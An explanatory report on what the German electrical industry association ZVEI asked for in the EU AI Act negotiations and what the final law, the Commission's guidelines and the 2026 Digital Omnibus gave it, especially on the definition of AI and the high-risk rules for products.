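# ZVEI and the EU AI Act: what the German electrical industry association asked for between 2021 and 2023, and what the 2024 law gave it

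## Who is ZVEI, and what was it responding to?

ZVEI is the trade association of Germany's electrical and digital industry. Its members make factory controllers, washing machines, medical scanners, radio modules, chips and cables. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on AI systems it classes as "high-risk", and leaves most other systems with light duties or none. The European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Between those dates, ZVEI published two statements on it. The first, from August 2021, comments on the proposal article by article. The second, from June 2023, is a shorter list of demands for the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on one text.

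ZVEI had 1,145 members at the time of those negotiations, from large groups to small and medium-sized firms, according to *ZVEI e. V.* (2023). This is its entry in the Lobbyregister, the public register of organisations that lobby the German parliament and federal government, and ZVEI supplies the information itself. The industry as a whole employed about 895,000 people in Germany and turned over about €224 billion in 2022. The Lobbyregister's *ZVEI e.V.* (2026) gives similar figures for the industry, with about 900,000 employees and a turnover of €225 billion for 2025, but only 1,087 members.

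The association changed its name between the two statements. ZVEI (2021) signed its comments as the Zentralverband Elektrotechnik- und Elektronikindustrie, the central association of the electrical engineering and electronics industry. By June 2023 it was the Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie, the association of the electro and digital industry, though it kept the old initials. *Electrifying Ideas*, by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs (2022), described the new brand, which ZVEI presented at its annual conference in Berlin.

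Members had different reasons to worry about an AI law. Makers of programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that have run machinery for decades, saw that the proposed definition of AI might cover their products. Medical device makers already needed an outside body's approval for many of their products, and the Commission had tied the high-risk class to that requirement. The directive on radio equipment was also on the list of product laws that could trigger the high-risk class, and radio equipment now includes products such as washing machines with Wi-Fi. ZVEI has a section just for large household appliances, with 22 manufacturers and a turnover of about €6.3 billion in 2023. ZVEI's June 2023 paper, *AI-Act*, cites the association's own survey of October 2021, in which 66% of the responding firms saw great importance in AI for their business model.

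### How a product gets its CE mark

Most of ZVEI's requests refer to the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the model for EU product law, which has had its present form since 2008. The model is easiest to follow through one product, such as a room thermostat that signals the boiler by radio.

The Radio Equipment Directive applies to the thermostat and starts with essential requirements. The thermostat must not endanger people or property. It must not cause electromagnetic disturbance or malfunction when exposed to it, and it must use the radio spectrum without harmful interference. The directive does not specify how thick the insulation has to be or how to measure the signal.

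Standards supply that detail. The European standards organisations draft them at the Commission's request, and company engineers do much of the work. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the thermostat meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a maker who takes another route has more to prove.

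The maker then carries out the conformity assessment by analysing the risks, testing the thermostat and compiling the technical documentation. It may always assess electrical safety and electromagnetic compatibility alone, but it may do the same for the use of the radio spectrum only if it has applied the harmonised standards in full. If it has departed from them, or if none exist, it must bring in a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has authorised. Without a standard, the maker therefore has to pay for an outside examination and wait for it. This helps explain why ZVEI insisted on timely standards.

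Finally, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and starts selling the thermostat. The CE mark is the maker's own assertion that the product complies. No public authority approves the thermostat beforehand, but market surveillance authorities check products once they are on the market.

### What the 2021 proposal added

The Commission built its AI proposal on this model. Under Article 6(1), an AI system became high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, or was itself a product, under one of the listed product laws, and if that product had to undergo third-party assessment. Suppose the thermostat contained a learning system that shut down the boiler when it detected a fault, and suppose a notified body had to assess the thermostat. The maker would then have had to run a risk management system over the AI's whole life, govern the training data, keep logs,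 provide for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would not have faced a separate AI procedure, since the AI requirements became part of the assessment under the product law, and one CE mark covered both. (Whether an outside check on radio spectrum should make a product's AI high-risk at all was one of the points ZVEI contested.)

A separate list covered uses classed as high-risk because of their risks to fundamental rights, such as recruitment software. For most of these uses, but not remote biometric identification, the provider (whoever develops an AI system and markets it under its own name) could assess the system alone.

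The electrical industry knew this structure well, but ZVEI objected to how much the Commission had added to it. Under the NLF, a maker's duties centre on the moment the product goes on the market, but several of the AI duties continued through the system's lifetime, and some fell on users. ZVEI wanted a specific justification for each addition. It argued that laws such as the Machinery Directive and the Medical Devices Regulation already dealt with the safety risks of AI inside products, and that such products could act only within their intended purpose.

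The Commission had a reason for going further. It had pointed out in its February 2020 White Paper that existing safety law mainly covers the risks present when a product goes on sale, whereas software updates and machine learning can change the product afterwards. ZVEI's argument about intended purpose is weakest for systems that change in this way, and much stronger for a controller whose program stays as the engineer wrote it. By 2023 ZVEI itself wanted the law to concentrate on AI that keeps learning in operation, which suggests it accepted that such systems pose a problem of their own.

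The NLF developed around hazards that a laboratory can measure, such as electric shock or radio interference. Fundamental rights raise a different sort of question, such as whether a recruitment system treats applicants fairly. The NLF works well for thermostats, but that does not show it can protect these rights.

### From White Paper to regulation

The White Paper had suggested binding requirements only where both the sector and the intended use of an AI system carried significant risk. The proposal came in April 2021, after fourteen months of discussion, and ZVEI published its comments four months later.

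In those comments, ZVEI welcomed the risk-based approach because it confined the stricter requirements to high-risk systems, and supported "in principle" the use of NLF procedures. It also approved of requiring only internal control for most of the listed stand-alone uses. It backed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test new systems under an authority's supervision, but asked for a clearer legal basis and for experimentation clauses that authorities could activate case by case. A short summary on ZVEI's website included both the endorsement and its main objection, that the scope was so broad that it covered conventional data analysis software.

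ZVEI gave up little by supporting the NLF. Under it, manufacturers assess many of their own products, and industry has a large part in writing the standards. ZVEI's 2023 register entry lists it as a member of DIN, the German standards institute, so it would naturally prefer the NLF to a licensing system or to technical rules from the Commission. ZVEI made a fair point that not all relevant stakeholders take part when the Commission writes "common specifications", its substitute for harmonised standards. But much the same complaint applies to standards committees, where a consumer group seldom has the staff to match a manufacturer's.

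The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022. On 25 April 2023 ZVEI published a position paper on a related problem, the short transition periods in new EU laws that require third-party assessment. Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, and ZVEI's German paper for the trilogue is dated the same day. The English version, ZVEI (2023), followed on 22 August, after the talks had begun.

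The 2023 paper is much shorter than the 2021 comments. ZVEI still supported regulation in principle, the risk-based approach and a close tie to the NLF, but it was now responding to competing amendments from Parliament and the Council. It preferred Parliament's removal of logic-based and statistical methods from the definition of AI. It asked for a transition period of at least 36 months, which matched the Council's figure, while Parliament and the Commission had proposed 24. ChatGPT had appeared since the 2021 comments, and Parliament had added rules for foundation models, the large general models behind such chatbots. ZVEI asked for these rules to be as light as possible. The paper does not mention sandboxes, which had taken up a section of the 2021 comments.

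Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, mentions sandboxes and real-world testing under national authorities, both of which suited ZVEI. It also announces a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk systems, which ZVEI had called difficult in industrial settings. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May.

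ZVEI kept asking for changes to the AI Act after it became law in 2024. ZVEI's *Verschlankung des AI Acts* ("Slimming down the AI Act", June 2025) singled out the high-risk rule for products as especially serious for the industry. A month later, in a paper on industrial AI, ZVEI (2025) argued that existing product law and the new Product Liability Directive already covered much of what the Act regulates, so the Act created double regulation, meaning two sets of rules for the same risk. ZVEI was already calling for further cuts in double regulation two months before the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (ZVEI, *Daniel Hager is the association's new president*, 2026).

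### Money, memberships and allies

ZVEI lobbies under its own name in Berlin and Brussels, and its 2023 paper carries registration numbers for both the German and the EU lobby registers. According to the German Lobbyregister, ZVEI spent just over €5.03 million on lobbying in 2022, and 27 named employees lobbied directly. One of them, Franziska Wirths, is a contact on both AI Act papers. The spending total is a poor guide to ZVEI's effort on the AI Act because it covers 45 fields of interest, from energy grids to copyright, and the 2023 entry neither breaks it down by law nor lists any meetings.

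The later Lobbyregister entry lists spending of about €5.66 million for 2025 and names 57 people. This does not mean the lobbying staff doubled, because the new list includes the president and the ten other board members. The work amounted to about 23 full-time posts. Five of the 57 had previously worked for a member of the Bundestag, a parliamentary group or the federal justice ministry. Four of those five left their public posts only after the AI Act had entered into force, so their moves cannot explain anything in its text.

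ZVEI's two declared projects on AI also date from after the negotiations. ZVEI entered the first, the Lobbyregister's *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des AI Acts* (2026), on 28 June 2024. It concerns how Germany implements the Act. The second, the Lobbyregister's *Rahmenbedingungen für Industrial AI verbessern* (2026), dates from July 2025 and goes much further. In it, ZVEI wants products that already fall under European product law removed from the Act's scope. In 2021 it had asked lawmakers to avoid double regulation and welcomed the link to product law.

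ZVEI could also make its case through European federations. In February 2023 twelve of them issued a joint statement on the AI Act and the NLF, including Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, and COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT. They supported building the Act on the NLF and wanted products classed as high-risk only where safety criteria in the sector's own law required an outside assessment. They accepted common specifications only as a temporary fallback. ZVEI had gone further in 2021, when it asked lawmakers to delete the article on common specifications.

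ZVEI did not sign the joint statement, but it had ties to several of the signatories. Orgalim (2025) lists it as one of three German member associations, and ZVEI (2016) described itself as part of this European umbrella organisation for the mechanical, electrical and metal industries, so it was very probably a member in 2023. ZVEI states that its safety and security section belongs to Euralarm, the federation for fire and security equipment. CAPIEL, the switchgear makers' committee, has a ZVEI e-mail account as its contact address in WELMEC's *European Coordinating Committee of Manufacturers of Electrical Switchgear and Controlgear (CAPIEL)*, a directory page of the European body for legal metrology. COCIR has more than ten national associations as members but does not name them in its brochure. ZVEI therefore had ways to feed its views into the joint statement, but these ties don't show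 whether it did.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI), the umbrella body to which ZVEI belongs, published its own trilogue paper on 19 September 2023. BDI's *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023) identifies which institution's wording German industry preferred for each disputed article. Its request on the high-risk rule for products is nearly a translation of the one ZVEI had made three months earlier, and it also calls 36 months the minimum for the transition. Shared drafting within BDI would explain the overlap, whichever association wrote the wording first, but the overlap is not evidence that a negotiator adopted it.

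The two papers differ on other points. BDI's paper has more than a page on foundation models and copyright, while ZVEI's has a few lines. BDI's paper also leaves out common specifications, which ZVEI rejected. BDI welcomed Parliament's extra duties for deployers, the businesses that use AI systems professionally, because these duties spread responsibility along the value chain. In 2021, ZVEI had wanted the law to entirely exclude such businesses, then called "users".

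The German government was more cautious than either association. The Council of the European Union (2022) circulated the government's comments on a compromise text in September 2022 as a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The government said its views were preliminary and reserved its position on biometric identification, which it was still discussing internally. It also proposed changes to how the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, described logic- and knowledge-based AI, the techniques ZVEI wanted removed from the definition of AI. It called these changes editorial, meant to improve readability and prevent misunderstandings about processes that other laws already regulate.

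## What did ZVEI want the law to count as AI?

Apart from a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, the AI Act applies only to "AI systems", and Article 3(1) defines the term. In the 2021 proposal the definition had two parts. An AI system was software that could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans had set. Its makers also had to have developed it with at least one technique from a list, as Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, explained. The list was in Annex I of the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, and had three families:

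- machine learning, including deep learning, in which a program works out from data how to do a task;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems and inference engines, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which revises a probability as data come in), and search and optimisation methods.

Almost any useful program generates outputs for an objective that a human has set, so the list was the main thing that separated AI from other software. According to the proposal's recitals, in the copy on EU Monitor, the Commission was to keep the list up to date through delegated acts, which are rules that the Commission adopts itself under a power the law gives it. Software outside the law in 2021 could therefore have come under it later if the list grew.

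ZVEI largely accepted the general part of the definition, which it traced to the OECD's 2019 recommendations on AI. In August 2021 it objected to the annex, whose list included logic-based and statistical methods. ZVEI argued that including these methods made it impossible to tell AI software from conventional data analysis tools. Its two examples were a programmable logic controller that keeps machinery safe and software that optimises appointment scheduling in hospitals.

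The hospital example is the stronger of the two, because the annex explicitly listed optimisation methods and a proposed schedule is clearly a recommendation. The case of a logic controller, which reads sensors, runs a program written by an engineer and switches outputs, is less clear. An engineer would call that logic, but the controller has no inference engine and is not an expert system, so a court might well have excluded it. But the annex gave examples of logic-based approaches rather than a full list, so a manufacturer could not have been sure until a court ruled. ZVEI's complaint about legal uncertainty was fair, even if its reading of the annex was too pessimistic.

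ZVEI had already defined AI in its 2018 position paper on human-centred AI in industry, *Menschenzentrierte Künstliche Intelligenz in der Industrie*, as an umbrella term for applications in which machines achieve human-like feats of intelligence. The paper names machine learning, language processing and deep learning, but not expert systems or statistics. However, it also describes the basic idea of AI as approximating the brain's ability to learn, judge and solve problems, which could cover expert systems because they are meant to judge and solve problems.

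### The narrower definition of 2023

By June 2023 ZVEI had a more specific demand. It wanted the definition to concentrate on machine learning and what it called modelling and explanation approaches, and especially to include systems that keep learning in operation and act autonomously. It did not want systems with logic- and knowledge-based applications, or systems that use statistical methods, to count as AI. ZVEI mentioned logic controllers again and now gave reasons for excluding them: industry has used them for decades, they do not keep learning in operation, and product law already regulates them.

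ZVEI never drafted wording for this definition, although it rewrote several others line by line in 2021. Its demand leaves open how to separate machine learning from statistical methods, since machine learning is largely statistical. Logistic regression, which estimates from data how likely a yes-or-no outcome is, appears in the textbooks of both fields, so a law that covered machine learning and exempted statistical methods would need a further test to separate them. It is also unclear how much should depend on learning in operation. The word "especially" suggests that machine learning would be enough for a system to count as AI. Yet ZVEI criticised both the Council's and Parliament's texts for having no explicit reference to continued learning, which suggests that it wanted the boundary there.

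ZVEI found both texts narrower than the Commission's proposal but still relatively wide. It welcomed Parliament's deletion of logic-based and statistical methods, but this was a doubtful way to narrow the law. The 2021 proposal covered only software built with a listed technique. Without a list, a logic-based system is covered whenever it fits the general wording of the definition. ZVEI may have recognized this risk, because it also asked for the recitals to reflect the deletion.

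### The 2024 definition

The final Article 3(1) has no list of techniques, so the European Commission no longer has one to amend. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the new definition into seven elements, several of which are relevant to ZVEI's demands.

The 2024 law defines an AI system as "machine-based", where the proposal had said "software". A comment in the Council of the EU's working paper on the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*, had warned that a definition centred on software might miss AI built purely in hardware. That matters to ZVEI, whose members make chips. The system's objectives may also be "explicit or implicit", so they no longer have to come from a human and can arise from the training data.

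The system must operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which Recital 12 describes as some degree of independence from human involvement. In the Commission's view, a system can meet this requirement even if a person enters every input by hand, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output.

The next element of the definition is adaptiveness, which recital 12 explains as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. This was the feature ZVEI most wanted in the definition. The law includes it, but only as something a system "may" exhibit after deployment, and the Commission concludes from that word that a system without it can still be AI. ZVEI's criterion therefore doesn't exclude any system from the definition.

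The law now distinguishes AI from other software by whether the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Under recital 12, inference means both obtaining the outputs and deriving models or algorithms from inputs or data, and it must go beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling.

Recital 12 also contains ZVEI's clearest gain. The definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which is a good description of an ordinary logic controller. Statistical methods are no longer a separate family. But the recital names two groups of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge. ZVEI had wanted the second group out of the recitals as well as the article. Recitals are not binding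 by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

The two passages are hard to reconcile, since people also write the rules of an expert system. The best way to do it is to distinguish programs by how they use their rules. A controller carries out instructions in the order the engineer fixed. An expert system for medical diagnosis selects and combines rules from a large stock for each patient, using an inference engine, so it can reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down for that case. This distinction works for the clear cases but less well for a large control program with hundreds of interlocking conditions, whose behaviour can also surprise the people who wrote it.

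### Three systems under three definitions

Suppose a factory that makes circuit boards uses three systems. A controller stops a press when someone opens the guard door. A quality monitor measures the thickness of every board, calculates the average and the spread, and raises an alarm when a board is too far from the average. A neural network inspects photographs of solder joints. Its manufacturer trained it on pictures labelled "good" or "defective" and froze it before sale, so it no longer learns.

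| System | 2021 proposal | ZVEI's 2023 demand | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule controller | Arguably AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| Statistical quality monitor | AI | Not AI | Probably not AI |
| Frozen neural network | AI | Not AI if learning in operation is required, otherwise AI | AI |

The monitor is probably outside the 2024 law, but much depends on how simple it is. The Commission excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can achieve, and an alarm based on an average and a spread seems to fit. It also excludes purely descriptive statistics, but its example is a sales dashboard that recommends nothing, whereas the monitor picks out boards for rejection. If the factory replaced the average with a model trained on fifty sensor readings to forecast defects, the system would be deriving a model from data and would probably count as AI.

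The neural network did all its learning before the sale, but that does not exclude it from the law's definition of AI. The Commission takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to the phase in which developers build the system, and it does not require every element of the definition to be present both then and when the system is in use.

A strict learning-in-operation test would have excluded the network from the definition of AI. That has some merit, because a frozen network stays the product the manufacturer tested, which suits a conformity assessment done once, before sale. But freezing a network does not correct errors it learned in training. If the training pictures contained hardly any cracked joints, the network may miss cracks on every board it inspects. Recruitment software that has learned a bias from past hiring decisions will keep repeating it. The strict test would also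 have excluded many systems that read medical images, and even the language models behind chatbots, which generally do not change their weights while people use them. ZVEI accepted that such models needed some rules, so it probably did not want the strict test. If so, the lack of a reference to continued learning was only a minor fault in the Council's and Parliament's texts.

### The case for a broad definition

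In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission said it wanted a definition that was "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". Recital 12 adds that the definition should agree with the work of international organisations and be flexible enough to cope with rapid technical change. ZVEI supported the Commission's aim in 2021. In 2023 it cited the late additions on foundation models as proof that AI regulation had to be technology-neutral, but in the same paper it asked for a definition built around one technology.

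Another argument is that a wrong diagnosis harms a patient equally whether doctors wrote the system's rules or a network learned them. The Commission's guidelines use early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of logic-based AI.

The Commission responds to worries about cost by arguing that meeting the definition of AI only brings a system within the Act's scope. It says in the guidelines that the vast majority of AI systems will not face any requirements under the Act, because the duties depend on risk. This is persuasive for an office program that sorts documents, but less reassuring for ZVEI's members. Once software in a machine counts as AI, its safety role can make it high-risk, so a company has to determine whether the software meets the definition before it can know whether it is high-risk.

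### The Commission's guidelines

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission (2025) published the first version of its guidelines on it four days later. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively. The Commission excluded four groups of systems from the definition: systems that improve mathematical optimisation, basic data processing systems, systems based on classical heuristics (such as a chess program that scores positions by fixed rules), and simple prediction systems.

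Some of these exclusions are generous to industry. They cover, for example, a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. The Commission also treats long-established use as a sign that an optimisation system does only basic data processing, which is close to ZVEI's argument for the logic controller. But ZVEI's 2025 paper on industrial AI, *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen*, states that industrial AI methods go back decades. If that is right, a method's age is a poor way to tell conventional software from AI.

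In June 2025 ZVEI complained that the guidelines were still too vague for industrial use. It pointed out that systems for mathematical optimisation can also perform "inference", although they are supposed to be outside the definition. It added that "basic data processing" was still open to interpretation and that the definition could still cover classic software.

ZVEI was right about inference. The Commission concedes that the optimisation systems can infer, but excludes them because they do not go beyond basic data processing. It then describes basic data processing as work without any learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The satellite network learns from data, so it cannot meet that description. The main problem with the term is therefore that the Commission uses it in two incompatible ways, rather than that it is open, as ZVEI said. The status of ZVEI's hospital scheduler is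 no clearer than it was in 2021. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques of AI, yet excludes systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. A software company could therefore cite the guidelines to argue either that the scheduler is AI or that it is not.

Others criticised the guidelines too. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report, finds no obvious logic behind the examples and argues that the Commission magnified recital 12's contradictions about human-defined rules. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* quotes the exclusion for simple prediction, under which a system may use machine learning and still fall outside the definition "due to its performance". Taken literally, this would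 exclude a neural network because it forecasts no better than a plain average.

The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025, six weeks after ZVEI's complaint, with the section on excluded systems unchanged. It has clarified little since. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) repeat the definition, note that not every software application or automated decision-making system meets it, and refer back to the 2025 guidelines. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed the definition of a safety component, but none of its recitals, collected on an independent website as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, is devoted to the definition of an AI system.

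## Which industrial products did ZVEI want kept out of the high-risk class?

Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by a listed EU law, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a third-party assessment. The list, which is in Annex II of the 2021 proposal and Annex I of the 2024 law, includes the laws on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices.

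The provision for an AI system that is "itself a product" matters mostly in medicine. Software that looks for tumours in CT scans is itself a medical device, so it is high-risk if its risk class requires a notified body, whether or not it is a safety component. In a factory machine, the AI is usually one part among many, so its classification depends heavily on what "safety component" means.

The second condition uses existing law to judge how dangerous a product is. Lawmakers had already decided which products were risky enough to need an outside examiner, so the Commission did not have to rank them again. This works well when the examiner checks for the same danger that the AI could cause, but ZVEI's best objections concerned products where the examiner does not.

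ZVEI was less critical of the other route into the high-risk class, the list of uses in Annex III. In 2021 it accepted that a list was in principle the right way to limit the class, but it wanted more discussion of the entries, especially because the Commission could add to them by delegated act.

### Does damage to property count?

The 2021 proposal defined a safety component as a component that fulfilled a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunctioning endangered "the health and safety of persons or property". ZVEI wanted to delete "property" because the Machinery Directive's definition of a safety component mentions only persons. It argued that simple quality control and predictive maintenance on a machine would otherwise become high-risk.

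ZVEI also objected that the "or" between the two alternatives was unclear. In its own wording, a safety component fulfils a safety function "so that its malfunctioning endangers" people. This would require a component to meet both tests instead of either one, which would have narrowed the law more than deleting the reference to property.

Suppose a metal press that workers load by hand departs from the harmonised standard, so a notified body must assess it. A neural network analyses the vibration of the main bearing to predict when it will wear out. If the prediction is wrong, the bearing seizes and the press stands idle for a week, but the guards still work and nobody gets hurt.

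Under the 2021 proposal, the network is a safety component, and therefore high-risk, because its failure endangers property. Under ZVEI's wording, it would not be a safety component or high-risk, because it performs no safety function and its failure endangers nobody. The 2024 law still covers components that either perform a safety function or endanger people or property when they fail, so the network is high-risk there too.

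However, ZVEI left the second condition out of its warning. Most machines don't need assessment by a notified body, so predictive maintenance on those machines would have stayed out of the high-risk class regardless of the definition.

Now suppose that the network monitors the brake that stops the press, and the workers rely on its forecasts. If it misses a fault, someone could lose a hand. The network is a safety component under both the proposal and the 2024 law. ZVEI's wording leaves a serious gap, because the manufacturer could argue that the brake performs the safety function and the network only schedules repairs.

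The case for dropping property is better. A fire that destroys a house also endangers the people in it, so AI that could cause one would still have counted as high-risk. The main loss would have been protection against damage to a manufacturer's own equipment, which the manufacturer can deal with in its contract with the supplier. Other product laws do protect property, though, including the Radio Equipment Directive.

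### The oven with Wi-Fi

ZVEI's second demand in 2021 was to take the Radio Equipment Directive off the list. It argued that the other listed laws call for a notified body for safety reasons. The Radio Equipment Directive calls for one only for radio spectrum use and certain other requirements, never for electrical safety.

Suppose an electric oven has a camera and an AI system that cuts the heat when food starts to burn, which makes the AI a safety component. If the oven has no radio, it comes under the Low Voltage Directive, which is not on the 2021 proposal's list and never requires a notified body, so the AI is not high-risk. If the manufacturer adds a Wi-Fi module that departs from the harmonised standard for radio spectrum, the oven needs a notified body for its radio, and the AI becomes high-risk even though the danger of fire has not changed.

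Removing the directive from the list would have meant that the two ovens were treated alike. The 2024 law kept the directive on the list, so the connected oven's AI remained high-risk.

The example shows that radio rules are a poor trigger for high-risk classification, but not that the AI in either oven is harmless. A lawmaker worried about kitchen fires could just as well have made both systems high-risk by adding the Low Voltage Directive to the list.

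It was also debatable whether the directive still "required" third-party assessment of a product if the manufacturer had applied the radio standards in full and could therefore assess it alone. Article 43(3) of the 2024 law suggests that such a product still counts as requiring third-party assessment. The article allows the manufacturer to assess the product alone only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering the AI requirements. This rule would be pointless if AI in such products could never be high-risk. On this reading, a Wi-Fi oven with a safety-related AI system is high-risk even if its radio follows the standards in full.

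In July 2024, the Commission drafted a paper on how the directive and the AI Act fit together. According to ZVEI, the draft contained considerable contradictions and would have unintentionally but greatly increased the number of high-risk systems. The paper was still unfinished in June 2025.

### The 2023 test

By June 2023 ZVEI had a more precise proposal than deleting a law from the list. It wanted a system as a whole to be high-risk only if the AI directly influences the safety-related elements that make third-party assessment of the product mandatory. The AI in the connected oven would not be high-risk, because it controls the heat and the assessment is required because of the radio. The bearing monitor would not be high-risk either, because it does not directly influence the parts of the press that can injure its operator.

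This was ZVEI's best idea on Article 6, because it ties the AI to the danger that the outside examiner is there to check. But it would have exempted too much in some products. Suppose a press needs a notified body because it can crush hands, and an AI system watches the hydraulic oil for overheating. The AI has no influence on the crushing hazard, so it would have stayed out of the high-risk class, even though an oil fire could kill the operator. The word "direct" is also difficult, because a manufacturer could call an AI system's influence indirect if it warns a worker, who then has to press the stop button.

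ZVEI noted in the same paper that neither Parliament nor the Council had clearly limited Article 6(1). The final text did not include ZVEI's test.

Negotiators added an exemption in Article 6(3), but it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, not to products. It covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already completed. A company that sells recruitment software can invoke it for a minor tool that puts applications into a uniform format, but the manufacturer of the press cannot invoke it for the bearing monitor, however small the danger. The manufacturer can argue only that the monitor is not a safety component or that the press needs no third-party assessment.

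### How much AI would be high-risk?

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission assumed that between 5% and 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk. ZVEI's 2023 paper contrasted this estimate with a March 2023 study by appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI. appliedAI classified 18% of the 106 business AI systems it examined as high-risk and could not determine the risk class of another 40%.

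The true share in that sample could therefore have been from 18% to 58%. The 18% does not show that the Commission's estimate was wrong, since the 106 systems were selected and are not a random sample of the market. The 40% is more informative, because people who had studied the draft law closely still could not classify those systems. Both estimates cover AI of every kind, including recruitment and credit scoring, so neither shows how many industrial products would be affected. The study also predates the Article 6(3) exemption.

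In early 2024, when the German government was planning to approve the Act, Wolfgang Weber, the chairman of ZVEI's management board, also complained mainly about legal uncertainty. He said the criteria for high-risk systems were "formulated too imprecisely", in a statement reproduced in EMR Executive Services' *ZVEI calls for quick clarification on the interpretation of the AI Act*. He warned that everyday industrial applications and even simple controls for household appliances might count as high-risk AI.

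Weber's worry was exaggerated for an ordinary washing machine, because a control program with fixed rules is not AI under the final definition and the Low Voltage Directive is not on the Act's list of product safety laws. The worry was justified for a connected appliance whose AI has some role in safety.

In a survey of its members that ZVEI cited in June 2025, 65% of the firms did not yet know how they would implement the Act, and only 30% agreed that it increased legal certainty. ZVEI does not give the number of respondents.

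### Section A or Section B?

Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, the AI Act applies directly, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, hardly any of the Act applies directly. Instead, the Commission must take the AI requirements into account when it makes rules under the laws for those products.

In June 2025 ZVEI asked lawmakers to exempt all Section A products from the Act. It wanted any necessary AI-specific requirements to be put in each product's own law and to go no further than the Act's. As an alternative, ZVEI suggested moving Section A into Section B.

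One of ZVEI's reasons was that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act define "safety component" differently. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, requires a safety component to be placed on the market independently, and the AI Act does not. An AI system built into a press at the factory can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

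The Digital Omnibus gave ZVEI a chance to push for merging the two sections. Parliament backed the merger on 26 March 2026, and 48 industry associations supported it. ZVEI defended it in April in a question-and-answer paper, *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus*. It argued that manufacturers had to put one product through two overlapping conformity assessments, which caused duplicate work and bottlenecks at the notified bodies.

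This overstates the problem, because Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the product's existing assessment. ZVEI acknowledges this later in the same document, but replies that the overlapping requirements remain even when the procedures merge, and that many notified bodies don't yet have authorisation under the AI Act. These complaints are sounder, and they are strongest for medical devices, where ZVEI points to two approaches to risk, one that minimises it and one that weighs it against the benefit.

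ZVEI cites a Commission estimate of up to €319,000 in additional costs for a single high-risk product, or between €23,850 and €40,400 if the company can use its existing systems, for instance for risk management. ZVEI expects the real costs to be higher. But the lower range is probably the better guide for established manufacturers, which already run such systems. ZVEI itself had argued in 2021 that a quality management system under the ISO 9001 standard should be able to cover the Act's requirements. ZVEI gives no calculation for its figure of €30 billion over five years for the whole system.

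Critics of the merger feared that it would split one set of AI rules into many, lower the level of protection, and leave a gap until the Commission had written the new rules. ZVEI answered that the requirements would stay the same and only move to other laws, as they already had for vehicles. On the gap, it argued that the existing system was hardly working either, because most harmonised standards were missing.

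That last answer is weak because missing standards delay compliance with requirements already in the law, whereas a merger would leave the requirements themselves still to be written. The level of protection would then depend on how faithfully the Commission carried them over.

Before the final negotiations, ZVEI's *Industrial AI in the AI Omnibus* called the Council's position insufficient. The association preferred Parliament's approach but would accept a mechanism the Council had outlined as "Option D".

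### Machinery moves, the rest stays

In the night before 7 May 2026, negotiators agreed to move machinery to Section B and leave every other law in Section A. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The protection they provide must be consistent with the AI Act's.

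The deadline partly resolves the objection about a gap, since the AI Act's own rules for high-risk products start to apply on the same day. But if the Commission is late, most of the AI Act will not apply to AI in machinery, and only the existing Machinery Regulation will cover it.

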